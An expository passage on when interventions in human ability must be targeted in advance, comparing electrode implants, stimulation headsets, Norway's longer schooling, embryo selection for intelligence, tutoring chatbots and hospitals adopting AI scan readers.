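A surgeon who implants an electrode must choose the site beforehand, because a hole in the wrong place may cause damage and a second operation carries risks. Hampson and colleagues could build their memory implant partly because earlier research had already led them to the hippocampus. The makers of a stimulation headset can instead try different electrode positions and current directions, provided they test for losses as well as gains. Someone drinking coffee or training a neural network doesn't have to choose a site.

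It is usually reasonable to adopt an intervention before knowing where in the structure of abilities it acts. Norway lengthened its schooling without knowing whether *g* would rise, and the extra years would have been worthwhile even if they had improved only reading and arithmetic. The government would have needed to know more before claiming that Norwegians had become more intelligent. Genetic selection is an exception because it is hard to correct. If parents choose an embryo for general intelligence and the score mainly predicts persistence at school, they may not find out for 20 years, after the choice has already shaped the person's life.

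The builder of a tool should usually decide on the system boundary and the stage early, because both affect the design. Bastani's two chatbots used the same model but differed because one was meant to help pupils solve the current problem and the other to help them solve the next one on their own. A developer who only wants to compare finished AI systems can decide later, as long as the tests record which software was running.

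A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans is an intermediate case. It can start using the system without deciding whether its radiologists have become better doctors, but it has to decide whether they must still be able to read a scan when the system fails. If they must, the hospital needs to test them without the system from the beginning, because it can't measure any loss of skill without knowing how much they had.
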